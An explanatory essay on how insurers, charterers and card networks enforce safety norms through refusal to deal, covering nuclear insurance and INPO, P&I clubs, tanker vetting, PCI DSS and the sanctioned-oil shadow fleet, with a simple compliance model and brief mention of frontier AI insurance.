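# When insurers, buyers and payment networks can enforce safety norms on an industry, and whether they could do so for frontier AI

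## What does it mean for a commercial counterparty to enforce a safety norm?

Private enforcement of a safety norm means using contract terms, prices and refusal to deal, rather than state penalties, to make a firm follow a safety rule. The enforcer is a commercial counterparty, meaning a firm that insures, buys from, supplies, finances or processes payments for another firm, and can refuse to do so. For example, an oil company can refuse to hire a badly maintained tanker, and an insurer can refuse to cover a factory without sprinklers. These refusals can change how owners run their ships and factories, because the owners need the business or the insurance.

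Most of the writing on the subject concerns insurers, and legal scholars call the practice "regulation by insurance". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools an insurer has. It can set each firm's premium by its risk, leave the firm to pay part of every loss, monitor its behaviour, make cover depend on certain precautions, refuse cover, or refuse a claim when the firm has broken the policy's terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer. The paper treats frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as the latest subject of a long-running debate.

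In that debate, scholars still disagree about how often insurance reduces harm overall, given moral hazard (the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss). Enforcement means only that the firm does what the norm requires. An insurer might get every factory it covers to install sprinklers and still see no fall in total damage, if owners who feel protected grow careless about other things.

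Exclusion counts as enforcement only when a counterparty refuses or ends cover, purchases, supply or network access because a firm broke a norm. CSIS's think-tank paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that US state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A company that loses cover this way has not broken a norm and cannot regain cover by improving its conduct. The insurer Beazley comes closer to enforcement because its underwriters now ask about a customer's AI governance as a condition of cover.

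The counterparty must also make the decision itself. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. Insurers refused the coverage, but governments had chosen the target, so this was state enforcement through private companies.

### Fire insurers and building codes

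Fire insurance is a simple example of how private enforcement works. Zachariah Allen, a nineteenth-century mill owner in Rhode Island, made his mill safer against fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer refused. By the company's own account, in FM's *Our history*, Allen then recruited like-minded mill owners to found a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, who pay for one another's losses. It insured only factories it considered good risks and returned any premium left at the end of the term. The company's executives inspected the mills themselves at first and later hired engineers to do it. According to the profile *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, what the inspectors learned about the causes of fires led in 1886 to a laboratory for testing sprinklers and other equipment.

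A mill owner who wanted this cover had to meet the standard, let the inspectors in and accept that the other members could turn him away. The members had good reason to be strict, since their own premiums paid for the damage when a careless member's mill burned.

Insurers of ordinary city buildings had a harder problem, because a well-built house can burn along with its neighbours. An account from the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes today, traces such codes to underwriters who had to pay out when a city burned. In 1905, a year after a fire burned through Baltimore for more than a day, the National Board of Fire Underwriters published a building code that *Fire Protection History Part 118.00* (Building Code Resource Library, 2013) identifies as the first model building code in the United States. Underwriters had also founded the National Fire Protection Association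 in 1896. Its codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Governments nearly always do, which CSIS attributes to insurers, who grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly.

CSIS goes further and argues that owners obey fire codes mainly because they could not otherwise buy fire insurance. The influence of insurance is hard to separate from that of the law here, because a city that has adopted a code can also enforce it, so the mills are a clearer example of enforcement by insurers.

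### Four regimes

American nuclear operators insure damage to their own plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers every licensed reactor site, according to SWK's online overview *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*. A separate body sets the safety norm. This is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities created in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's standards often go beyond federal rules, and its teams evaluate each plant about every two years and score it from 1 to 5. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, members have instructed INPO to give NEIL its evaluation reports, NEIL reads them for problems that bear on insurability, and the results affect premiums. If a utility does not respond to criticism,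 INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) noted that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance, and that INPO had never needed to use it. Membership is voluntary. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

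Shipowners insure against liability for oil spills, collisions, injured crew and damaged cargo through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are also mutuals. Each member pays a "call" into a common fund and owes a further call if claims exhaust it. A club expects its members to meet the safety and pollution rules of the country where the ship is registered, and it sends its own inspectors. *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* (Grbić, Čulin and Perković, 2018) counts 292 items in a club inspection, which a tanker undergoes about once every two years. A club can withhold cover by turning away an owner with a bad reputation, rejecting a claim where the owner knew of a danger and ignored it, or asking a member with reckless losses to leave. Nearly all major oil terminals require cover, so an owner without it has few places to take an oil cargo.

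Oil companies, as buyers, also enforce a safety norm on the same ships. In the 1980s tanker ownership passed from the oil companies to independent owners, some of them inexperienced or willing to save money on safety, but the public still blamed cargo owners for spills. Grbić and colleagues write that the companies responded by checking ships before hiring them, which the trade calls vetting. Since 1993 they have shared inspection reports through a programme described in *SIRE 2.0*, published by their association, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF). An accredited inspector boards the ship and works through a questionnaire that an algorithm compiles for each inspection. It includes every core question that applies to the ship and rotates the others so that the crew cannot predict them. The report goes into a database, where members can buy it for £47. Each company judges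 the report for itself, as there is no pass or fail grade, and usually considers other evidence too. bp's *Vessel clearance* mentions casualty data, government port inspections and feedback from terminals. A company enforces the norm by withholding the charter, the contract to carry its oil. According to bp's *SIRE inspections*, bp will not use a ship with inspection findings until the owner has dealt with all of them and a bp superintendent has found the ship suitable.

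Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard hold merchants to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which covers how a business stores, processes and transmits card details. The networks usually have no contract with the merchant. They deal with the acquirer, the bank or processor that connects the merchant to the network and is responsible to the network for the merchant. When a merchant breaks the standard, the network can charge the acquirer, which passes the charge on under its own contract with the merchant. The most severe penalty for the merchant is losing the ability to take card payments. The standard protects money and personal data and has little to do with physical safety, so it is the least like a safety norm of the four examples. It is also the only one in which the enforcer works mainly through an intermediary that it can penalise.

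### A simple model

A firm in any of these industries has to decide whether complying with a safety norm is worth the cost, and its counterparty has to decide whether the norm is worth enforcing. The model below is a simplification made for this comparison and does not come from the insurance literature.

Suppose a firm ignores the norm for a year. It saves C, the cost of complying. With probability d the counterparty discovers the breach, and with probability x it then excludes the firm. Exclusion costs the firm G, which is what it loses after turning to its best alternative, such as another insurer or another customer. The expected penalty is therefore d × x × G, and the firm complies when

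C < d × x × G

The counterparty has its own sum to do. Let R be the expected accident loss that enforcement avoids, counting everyone who would have suffered it, and let s be the share of that loss that would have fallen on the counterparty. Against this it sets M, the cost of monitoring, and F, the business it forgoes by turning firms away. It enforces when

s × R > M + F

A tanker gives a worked example. All the numbers are invented.

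| Symbol | Meaning | Tanker example | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yearly cost of complying | $0.4 million | |
| d | Chance that the charterer discovers neglect | 0.5 | Observability |
| x | Chance that it then refuses the ship | 0.5 | Credible threat to exclude |
| G | Owner's loss if refused, after its best alternative | $3 million, then $1 million | Leverage |
| s | Charterer's share of accident losses | 0.2, then 0.1 | Loss share |
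| R | Expected loss avoided each year | $0.5 million | |
| M | Charterer's monitoring cost | $0.03 million | |
| F | Business the charterer forgoes | $0.05 million | |

An owner who neglects maintenance saves $0.4 million a year. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 million, or $0.75 million, so the owner does the maintenance. Suppose a second charterer then appears that pays somewhat less but does not ask about the ship's condition. The first charterer still inspects as often and refuses as readily, but refusal now costs the owner only $1 million because the owner can turn to the second. The expected penalty drops to $0.25 million, which is less than the savings from neglecting maintenance, so the owner stops doing it.

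More inspection could make up for this if G doesn't fall too far. With G at $1 million and x still at 0.5, the owner complies again only if d rises above 0.8. If G falls below $0.4 million, the first charterer can't make the owner comply, because even certain discovery and refusal would cost the owner less than the maintenance. The ship then keeps sailing in poor condition with someone else's oil, so the first charterer has protected itself but the coastline is no safer. Something like this second market exists. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, describes a growing divide between the tankers that the oil majors use and lightly regulated "shadow fleets" that carry sanctioned cargoes.

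Suppose proper maintenance halves the yearly chance of a $100 million spill, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so R is $0.5 million. A charterer that would bear a fifth of the loss, in damages and lost reputation, saves $0.1 million by enforcing and spends $0.08 million, so it enforces. If it would bear only a tenth, it saves $0.05 million and has no reason to enforce, even though the maintenance is still worth doing. Maintenance and monitoring together cost $0.43 million and avoid $0.5 million of expected damage.

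The four conditions are not independent. A charterer that is short of ships has a high F, and an owner who knows this will expect a low x whatever the charterer's written policy. A higher d usually means a higher M. No single counterparty has much control over G, because it depends on what the rest of the market will accept.

Insurers face moral hazard, which buyers mostly avoid. In this model, the more of the loss an insurer covers, the larger the owner's net cost of complying, and the larger the threat the insurer needs. The example assumes that the owner's insurer pays for spills, so the owner gains nothing directly by preventing one. If the owner instead had to bear half of the $0.5 million, neglect would save it only $0.15 million on balance, and even the weakened penalty of $0.25 million would be enough to make it comply. Trout likewise ties the size of moral hazard mainly to the policy's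 limits.

The model covers a single period, while most of these relationships last for years. An owner who expects to trade for two decades has more to lose than one season's charters, which raises G. But exclusion is often temporary. At bp, for example, a ship can return once its owner has fixed the faults. INPO's gradual escalation makes sense only between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other.

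It also treats firms as risk-neutral, so a 25 percent chance of losing $3 million counts the same as a certain loss of $0.75 million. An owner with one ship and a large loan would probably fear the gamble more than the certain loss and comply sooner. An owner already close to bankruptcy might fear it less because it has little left to lose. It leaves out higher premiums too. NEIL can charge a badly run plant more without refusing to insure it, and this penalty is smaller than exclusion but far more likely.

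Finally, the model assumes that the norm is sound and that following it makes accidents less likely, which the tanker trade gives some reason to doubt. Grbić and colleagues counted 13 overlapping survey regimes for tankers and estimated that inspections cost at least $33,600 a ship on average. They worry that preparing for inspections tires crews, and that owners recover the money by spending less elsewhere, perhaps on things that matter more for safety.

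## When does refusal by an insurer or buyer hurt a firm?

A refusal hurts a firm badly (a high G in the model above) only if something stops the firm from going elsewhere. There are three main obstacles in the four regimes.

The simplest case is when the firm has few insurers or buyers to choose from. When there are many, competition tends to undercut the strict ones, and a firm refused by a careful insurer can often find a less careful one. Trout cites critics of regulation by insurance who have found insurers underpricing risk to gain market share and failing to coordinate with one another.

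Refusal also hurts a firm more when the law requires insurance, because a firm that can't get cover can lose its right to operate. Where insurance is optional, the firm can go uninsured and bear its own risk, or leave its victims to bear it. But a legal requirement doesn't give any particular insurer leverage, because the firm can buy the policy from whichever insurer sells it most readily.

Finally, competing insurers or buyers can rely on the same standard or database. A firm that fails the standard then fails it with all of them, even if there are many and they never discuss the firm.

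### Nuclear operators

An American nuclear plant needs two kinds of insurance, and each is available from only one source. Liability cover compensates the public after an accident, and property cover pays to stabilise and decontaminate the plant. According to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a July 2025 summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), owners carry $500 million of private liability cover per site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies, is the only pool that sells it. The NRC also requires at least $1.06 billion of property cover per site, which only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides. Owners cannot use ordinary insurers instead, because all US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

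The NRC introduced the property insurance requirement after Three Mile Island because it feared that an operator might not be able to pay for cleanup. For liability, the eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* let the NRC suspend or revoke a licence if the operator's financial protection is inadequate. An operator must also show the NRC, at least 30 days before a liability policy ends, that it has renewed the policy or has other protection, so the NRC learns of a refusal before the cover lapses.

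These rules leave operators some alternatives to insurance. An operator can meet the liability requirement from its own resources if three years of audited accounts show that it clearly has enough. The property rule for plants licensed under the NRC's newer Part 53, printed in the eCFR's *Insurance required to stabilize and decontaminate plant following an accident*, requires "reasonable steps" to obtain insurance at reasonable cost, or an equivalent amount of protection. A rich utility could perhaps go without an insurer, but it would be expensive. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its liability cover in 2025. If an operator had to set aside $500 million instead, and gave up a 5 percent return on the money, it would still carry the risk and would forgo $25 million a year, which is a heavy penalty but much smaller than losing the plant.

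INPO has no such law behind it and gets its leverage largely through NEIL. NEIL is the only supplier of the property cover, so INPO makes a serious threat when it warns that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. A suspended utility that lost NEIL's cover would have to satisfy the NRC by some other means or stop running its reactors. But INPO wrote "limit" rather than "end", so a suspended utility may not always lose its cover.

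Nuclear operators created much of this concentration in insurance themselves. According to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, an account of nuclear liability insurance, operators founded mutuals from 1973 onwards to compete with the existing insurers, and one of these, NEIL, came to dominate property cover in the United States. A large group of dissatisfied operators could presumably found another mutual, but a single utility refused by its peers could not, because a mutual needs other members to share the losses.

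### Shipowners and P&I clubs

Shipowners have more choice. The leading clubs belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs, which covers about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). But the Group's twelve members compete with each other, and an owner refused by one can apply to the other eleven. Insurance Business' *Skuld lifts mutual P&I tonnage 6% at 2026/27 renewal* describes tonnage growth as a key measure of that competition. Skuld, a Norwegian club, insured 128 million gross tonnes at the 2026 renewal and expected to approach 140 million during the year, while its rival Gard reported 311 million.

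The 90 percent figure also depends on counting by tonnage. Hilgenstock, Kravtsev and Pavytska (2025), in *Oil Spill Insurance and the Shadow Fleet*, searched 42 public insurance databases for about 14,000 tankers and found an insurer for 8,935 of them. Group clubs covered 8,127, which is 91 percent of the tankers with a known insurer but only 58 percent of all tankers. Most of the gap is in small ships. Group clubs covered 83 percent of tankers above 10,000 deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry) and 29 percent of those below.

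Treaties make some forms of cover compulsory. Under the Civil Liability Convention, which governs compensation for tanker spills, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of persistent oil (oil that does not evaporate quickly) must have a certificate confirming "insurance or other financial security". Hilgenstock and colleagues explain that the insurer first issues a document called a Blue Card. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, then decides whether the cover is adequate and, if so, issues the certificate. Port authorities check the ship's documents before admitting it.

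The certificate lasts only as long as the policy. MarineLink's *Wakashio Spill Highlights Importance of Adopting Latest International Legal Instruments* reproduces guidance from Denmark's maritime authority, which told owners that they must renew certificates yearly when the insurance expires and that ships must not operate without them. A club that declines to renew a policy can therefore put an owner out of the trade within a year, unless another insurer covers the ships.

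Another insurer may well provide cover, because the treaty does not require a policy from a Group club. According to IUMI, the marine insurers' international association, some of its members sell liability cover directly for a fixed premium. The insurance requirement is therefore weak unless flag states examine unfamiliar insurers carefully. Türkiye submitted a paper, *Risk of Uninsured and Unsafe Ships* (2025), to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, the intergovernmental body that pays for spills when the owner's insurance falls short. It described the difficulty of verifying policies and asked other governments to share any lists of reliable insurers.

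Ship classification gives the clubs a common minimum standard. A classification society surveys a ship and certifies that its hull and machinery meet technical standards. A ship that fails can lose its P&I cover, its contracts and its access to some ports, as Hilgenstock and colleagues point out. No Group club is likely to insure a ship without an approved classification, according to *Who pays for a shadow fleet oil spill?* (Gehrke, 2026), so an owner whose ship is out of class probably can't get cover by switching clubs.

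### Oil companies and card networks

Oil companies that hire tankers have neither advantage, because there are many of them and no law obliges a tanker owner to work for any particular one. Their leverage depends on OCIMF's shared inspection reports.

Sharing inspection reports can make it much more likely that every buyer refuses an unsafe ship. Suppose the owner of a neglected tanker approaches five oil companies, and each inspects the ship separately with a 50 percent chance of noticing the neglect. All five will notice only about 3 percent of the time, so the owner will almost certainly find a customer. If the companies instead share the report from one inspection with the same odds, the chance that all five refuse the ship rises to 50 percent, with a fifth of the inspections. The drawback is that if the inspector misses a problem, all five companies miss it.

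The calculation assumes that all five companies would reject the ship on the same evidence, although each company judges the report for itself. It also assumes that no sixth customer will hire the ship without looking at the report.

A few networks dominate card payments. In its 2024 antitrust suit against Visa, the US Department of Justice said Visa handled more than 60 percent of American debit transactions. A shop can't easily make up for losing Visa by accepting other cards, because its customers choose which cards they carry. No law requires a shop to take cards, but doing without them would hurt an online shop far more than a market stall.

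Acquirers are more numerous, but every acquirer that handles Visa payments answers to Visa, so one that signed a merchant another had dropped would face the same problem. Mastercard also keeps a list, called MATCH, of merchants that acquirers have dropped for serious reasons, including violations of the card data standard. Acquirers check it before signing a new merchant, much as oil companies use the inspection database.

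### Tankers carrying sanctioned oil

Leverage failed most clearly against the fleet that carries oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela outside the usual system. The Russian part grew quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the G7 countries and their allies barred their own companies from insuring or carrying Russian oil unless it sold below a price cap. Russia responded by assembling ageing tankers with obscure owners and insurers outside the G7 (Kaca and Pastucha, *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, 2026).

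Estimates of the fleet's size vary with which ships analysts count. Kaca and Pastucha put the ships dedicated to Russian oil at 700 or more. S&P Global, as reported in (Re)in Asia's *IUMI 2025* (2025), included other sanctioned trades and counted 978 tankers, or 18.5 percent of the world market. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 ships, or 15 to 20 percent. These percentages imply a world fleet of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tankers. Hilgenstock and colleagues counted 14,000, many of them small, and a fleet of about 1,000 would be only about 7 percent of that total.

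It is hard to find out what insurance these ships carry. Hilgenstock and colleagues found Group cover for 29 percent of the tankers that moved Russian crude in 2024, compared with more than 90 percent of those that carried only non-Russian cargoes. Tankers that carried more Russian crude were less likely to have Group cover. The researchers could identify an insurer for only 17 percent of the tankers that had carried Russian oil and had no known link to the sanctioning countries through ownership, management, flag or insurance. The rest may still have been insured, because Russian insurers disclosed their cover of just 220 tankers, and Ingosstrakh, which reportedly insures much of the shadow fleet, disclosed none.

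Estonia and Finland radioed more than 2,000 tankers between 2024 and mid-2025 to ask for proof of insurance. Gehrke writes that more than nine in ten produced a certificate, and that about a third of the certificates came from sanctioned Russian or Russian-linked insurers. No government has published how many were genuine. Nearly all these ships could show that they had complied with the compulsory-insurance rule, but outsiders could not tell whether an insurer would pay.

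The *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India, suffered an explosion off Yemen in June 2026. Its crew abandoned it, and on June 30 it ran aground in an Omani marine reserve. By August oil had reached the mainland. A maritime risk consultant quoted by Gehrke estimated the cleanup alone at $200 million to $500 million, and no insurer has come forward. The ship's last registered owner was a Marshall Islands company that had dissolved in February. Its claimed registration was in Cameroon, which had suspended its international register, also in February, after finding that two fraudulent websites were issuing its flag.

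The international compensation fund could pay up to about $279 million for such a spill, even if the ship was uninsured. But MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026) reported that the fund had told Reuters it would not contribute to the cleanup because the incident was being treated as an "act of war". Gehrke notes that the fund would have to prove this and that Oman has three years to go to court. In November, Omani officials were still dealing with the cargo of a tanker aground off the same island, according to Al-Monitor's *Oman monitors handling of oil tanker run aground off its coast* (2026).

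The explosion may have been an attack, so the case is poor evidence that ships outside the clubs are badly maintained. It is better evidence about the insurance rule, because the ship sailed with no identifiable insurer even though Russia, where it loaded, and India, where it was going, had both accepted the treaties. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists both countries as members of the compensation fund.

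In an earlier case that did not involve an attack, the articulated barge *Gulfstream* capsized and sank off Tobago in February 2024, spilling an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. The incident summary from IOPC Funds (2025) lists the flag state as "Unknown" and the P&I insurer as "None". According to the Funds' annual report, the spill helped prompt member governments to adopt resolutions on uninsured and unsafe ships.

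The sanctioned trade survived because the owners could replace every service they had lost. Refiners in China, India and Turkey bought the oil, and Russian companies sold insurance. When other flags became harder to get, Russia offered its own. The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers have switched to the Russian flag* (2026) reports that 107 tankers joined the Russian register after the start of 2025, increasing its size by 36 percent. The buyers probably mattered most, because a certificate from an obscure insurer is of little use to an owner unless a port will admit the ship and a refinery will take the oil.

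Kaca and Pastucha found that exclusion still forced Russia to sell its crude at a discount and pay more for transport and insurance. Russia also went back to Western shipping for some cargoes, switching between the two systems as circumstances changed. In the model's terms, G was more than zero but less than the gain from carrying on.

This was not a straightforward test of the clubs' safety rules, because governments drove the clubs out of the trade and most of these ships did not first fail an inspection. Lin, in *Governments should address shadow fleet's safety issues in sanction rules*, reports that some people in shipping blame the sanctions for part of the danger, complaining that blacklisted ships lose access to maintenance as well as insurance in much of the world. It took a major oil exporter with a great deal of money at stake to create a parallel market of insurers, flags and refineries,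 which an ordinary owner with a rusty tanker could not have done.

Once the market exists, however, other owners whose old tankers no longer satisfy a club or an oil company can sell them into the sanctioned trade instead of repairing or scrapping them. In Hilgenstock and colleagues' data, tankers without Group cover averaged 18.1 years old, against 14.4 for those with it, which is consistent with such sales but doesn't prove them. If such sales are common, the clubs have lost some leverage over the oldest ships even in lawful trades.

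Governments can block some of these workarounds. Under diplomatic pressure, several flag states have removed shadow tankers from their registers, leaving more of them stateless or falsely registered. Kaca and Pastucha point out that this gives other countries wider grounds to detain the ships in international waters. European countries detained more than a dozen tankers in EU waters in 2025 and 2026, a small share of a fleet of 700.

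### Concentration, compulsion or shared standards?

The regimes differ in what a refused firm can do next, and so in which obstacle matters most.

| Regime | Best alternative after refusal | Main source of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear property insurance | Prove equivalent protection to the NRC | Concentration |
| P&I clubs | Another club, or an insurer outside the Group | Legal compulsion |
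| Tanker vetting | A charterer that ignores the shared reports | Shared reports |
| Card networks | Cash, bank transfers or another network | Concentration |

For nuclear plants, timing is part of the reason to think that concentration among insurers matters. Operators founded their first mutual in 1973, several years before the NRC made property insurance compulsory, so they evidently wanted the cover anyway. The law made being without it more damaging. But if ten insurers competed to sell that cover, a utility with a poor INPO rating could probably find one that cared less about the rating.

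It is less clear how much refusal by a club hurts a shipowner. Together the clubs insure a very high share of tonnage, but an owner can move between them, and their common requirement for classification sets only a minimum standard. Owners need a club chiefly for the certificate, and the sanctioned fleet shows how far that need depends on governments. The treaties stayed in force, but the clubs lost their influence over those ships because flag states and ports accepted other certificates or failed to check them.

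Tanker vetting is the easiest of the four to escape because it relies almost entirely on shared information. A tanker owner only has to find a customer who doesn't check the database. The card networks are harder to escape because a merchant would have to persuade its own customers to pay some other way.

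## How does a counterparty find out whether a firm complies?

Even an insurer or buyer with plenty of leverage can't enforce a norm if it never learns of violations. In the model, d is the chance that a counterparty learns of a violation. Counterparties mostly raise d by sending an inspector or reading a report from one that someone else sent. The main inspections in the four regimes differ in who chooses the inspector and who pays.

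| Inspection | What the inspector examines | How often | Who picks the inspector | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO evaluation | How staff run and maintain the plant | About every two years | INPO | All members, through dues | The utility, INPO and NEIL |
| Classification survey | Hull and machinery | Yearly, with a thorough survey every five years | The shipowner, by choosing the society | The shipowner | The owner and flag state, and insurers that ask |
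| P&I condition survey | The ship, its equipment and safety practices on board | About every two years for a tanker | The club | The club or the shipowner | The club and the owner |
| SIRE 2.0 inspection | Equipment, procedures and crew | Often every six months | An oil company | The shipowner | Oil companies and others with access to the database |
| PCI DSS assessment | Systems that handle card details | Yearly, with scans every three months | The merchant | The merchant | The merchant, its acquirer and the card networks |

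### Nuclear plants

A full INPO review brings 18 to 25 specialists to a plant. They examine equipment and records, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. When practicable, they also watch refuelling and startups. They compare what they see with written criteria in 15 areas, including maintenance, training and fire protection. A smaller team visits at the two-year mark between full reviews, and its size depends on how well the plant has been doing. The utility's chief executive hears the results at a meeting when the visit ends.

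A newsletter from IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union with members at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, describes one visit. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks following jobs across the site and found five strengths and two areas for improvement.

Between visits, plants send INPO operating data every month, and its staff check it for early signs of decline. INPO spends about $110 million a year, or about $2 million for each of the country's 54 plants. The money comes mostly from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. Devanney, a critic who calls INPO "paperwork obsessed", says a plant pays about as much in dues as it does in liability premiums. A utility can't lower its dues by switching to a more lenient evaluator.

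Insurers also carry out their own inspections. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the liability pool, employs engineers and radiation specialists who inspect the plants it covers. ANI's *Engineering* lists workers' radiation protection, discharges from the plant, emergency planning and fire protection among the areas they inspect. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, these visits supplement those of the NRC and INPO and provide information for underwriting and setting premiums. NEIL, the property insurer, writes inspection into its contracts. Its 2001 policy for the South Texas plant, reproduced in STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2002), has conditions headed "Concealment, Fraud" and "Inspection and Suspension".

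### Ships

A classification surveyor examines a ship every year. Every five years the survey is much more thorough, and technicians measure how much steel remains in the hull. The result is that the ship is either in class or out of it. The first classification society, founded in London in 1760, assigned each hull one of five grades, which gave underwriters more information. A modern certificate helps an insurer decide whether to accept a ship but is of little help in setting the premium.

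A ship's owner chooses and pays the classification society that inspects it, and more than 50 organisations offer the service. In 2000 the European Commission complained that commercial pressure had weakened confidence in their work. An owner whose surveyor demanded expensive repairs could look for a more tolerant society, a practice the trade calls class hopping. In 2009 the International Association of Classification Societies, which has twelve members, agreed that no member would accept a ship until its owner had made the improvements its previous society required. The agreement doesn't bind societies outside the association.

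P&I clubs have reason to want a second opinion, and each club chooses its own surveyor. Besides routine visits, a club often asks for a condition survey before it accepts an older ship or after a worrying claim. The surveyor lists defects, and the club can make cover depend on the owner repairing them by a certain date.

A shipowner asks an oil company to arrange a SIRE inspection and pays for it, but the oil company appoints the inspector. While aboard, the inspector records answers on a tablet, including how well crew members carry out their tasks. The owner can comment on the findings before other companies receive the report. Many of these companies want a report less than about six months old.

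A dangerous ship can pass two layers of inspection. The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It had valid certificates from its classification society, a surveyor had been aboard the month before, and Total, the oil company that chartered it, had vetted and accepted it. French courts later convicted both the classification society and Total, which they found had been careless in its vetting.

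### Card data

A PCI DSS assessor has much less to look at. A large merchant usually hires an assessment firm from a list approved by the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card networks founded. The assessor reads policies, interviews staff, checks firewall settings and access rights, and tests a sample of the systems that handle card details. Another approved company scans the merchant's internet-facing systems every three months. The merchant then gives its acquirer a signed statement that it complies, and the acquirer reports to the networks.

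Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire, and nobody independent checks their answers, apart from any scans. The result is a yes or no, like a class certificate. An acquirer can use it to demand fixes, but it is a poor basis for matching fees to small differences in how careful merchants are.

### What makes a practice observable?

Corrosion in a ship's hull is among the easiest safety problems to inspect. The rust stays in place, an inspector can measure the thickness of the remaining steel with a gauge, and an owner can't replace a corroded plate the night before a survey. Corrosion also spreads over years, so last year's measurement is still useful.

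Physical traces help only if somebody examines them and acts. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold in the coolant. The acid had left rust-coloured deposits for years, but neither the operator nor outside inspectors had found the cavity beneath them. INPO began special review visits for such leaks in 2003.

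Stable equipment also makes inspection easier. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, so INPO can compare a plant with its own past and with similar plants. A crew's usual behavior is harder to observe, because the crew can follow every procedure while a visitor is watching. The simulated emergencies help because they test competence, which is harder to fake than tidy paperwork. The rotating questions in SIRE 2.0 serve a similar purpose.

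Inspectors also depend on records, which are most reliable when someone else would notice a false entry. If a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, the grid loses the reactor's output and the operator has to tell the NRC, so a utility could hardly leave the shutdown out of its figures. Ships' engineers, by contrast, keep their own log of how they dispose of oily waste, usually with no outsider present. American prosecutors have brought many cases against crews that pumped the waste into the sea and falsified the log.

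Frequent small failures can show that a serious one is becoming more likely. The number of significant main generator failures at American nuclear plants doubled between 1999 and 2003, according to INPO, and in 2004 the industry began review visits aimed at the problem. A plant that has several generator failures may be neglecting maintenance elsewhere. Insurers need such signs because meltdowns are too rare to learn much from. A merchant with weak card security, by contrast, can go for years without a visible problem and then lose millions of card numbers at once.

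How much an inspection tells a counterparty also depends on how quickly firms fall out of compliance afterwards. Suppose every firm complies on the day of its yearly inspection, and each month 5 percent of those still complying stop doing so until the next inspection. By the end of the year only 54 percent still comply, even though every inspector's report was accurate. If the monthly rate is 0.5 percent, 94 percent still comply. The steel in a ship's hull is closer to the slower rate, while a merchant's computer network may be closer to the faster one, since an employee can open a gap in a firewall in minutes.

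More frequent visits would help, but they cost more and interrupt the firm's work. Continuous data is often better where the firm produces it anyway, as nuclear plants do. Card networks have unusually good data on one precaution, because every payment record shows whether the terminal read the card's chip or its magnetic stripe, which is far easier to copy. A network can therefore check this at every sale without visiting a shop.

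### Who should see the report?

Inspectors learn more when staff speak freely, and staff speak more freely when they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO says it keeps its reports confidential because misuse by outsiders would make its members less forthcoming and its own criticism less candid. Members may not pass the reports outside their organisations and are supposed to keep INPO's documents out of litigation.

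Even INPO's confidentiality has limits. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first alerts the utility, and if the utility doesn't report the violation, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. Results also leak, as when the union newsletter called Nine Mile Point "an INPO 2 plant", on what it described as a scale of 1 to 4.

Under the arrangement with NEIL, an engineer who admits a weakness to an evaluator may be raising the company's premium, so it is a little surprising that people are still candid. It probably helps that the utilities own NEIL. Some of the frankest criticism may also never reach the insurer in writing, because INPO's teams often give the chief executive their more intuitive judgments in person at the closing meeting.

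Stock insurers and their clients have a less comfortable relationship. Trout cites critics who have found insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by checking boxes or even hiding information. An insurer that pays for lawsuits wants to know about a problem, but may not want a plaintiff's lawyer to find a document describing it.

Because a plant's evaluation is secret, nearby residents can't read it, and independent researchers can't easily test whether a poor score predicts an accident. Even a regulator that can read the evaluations may make little use of them. In 1991 GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, found that the NRC could see INPO's evaluation reports but did not routinely base regulatory action or licensing decisions on them.

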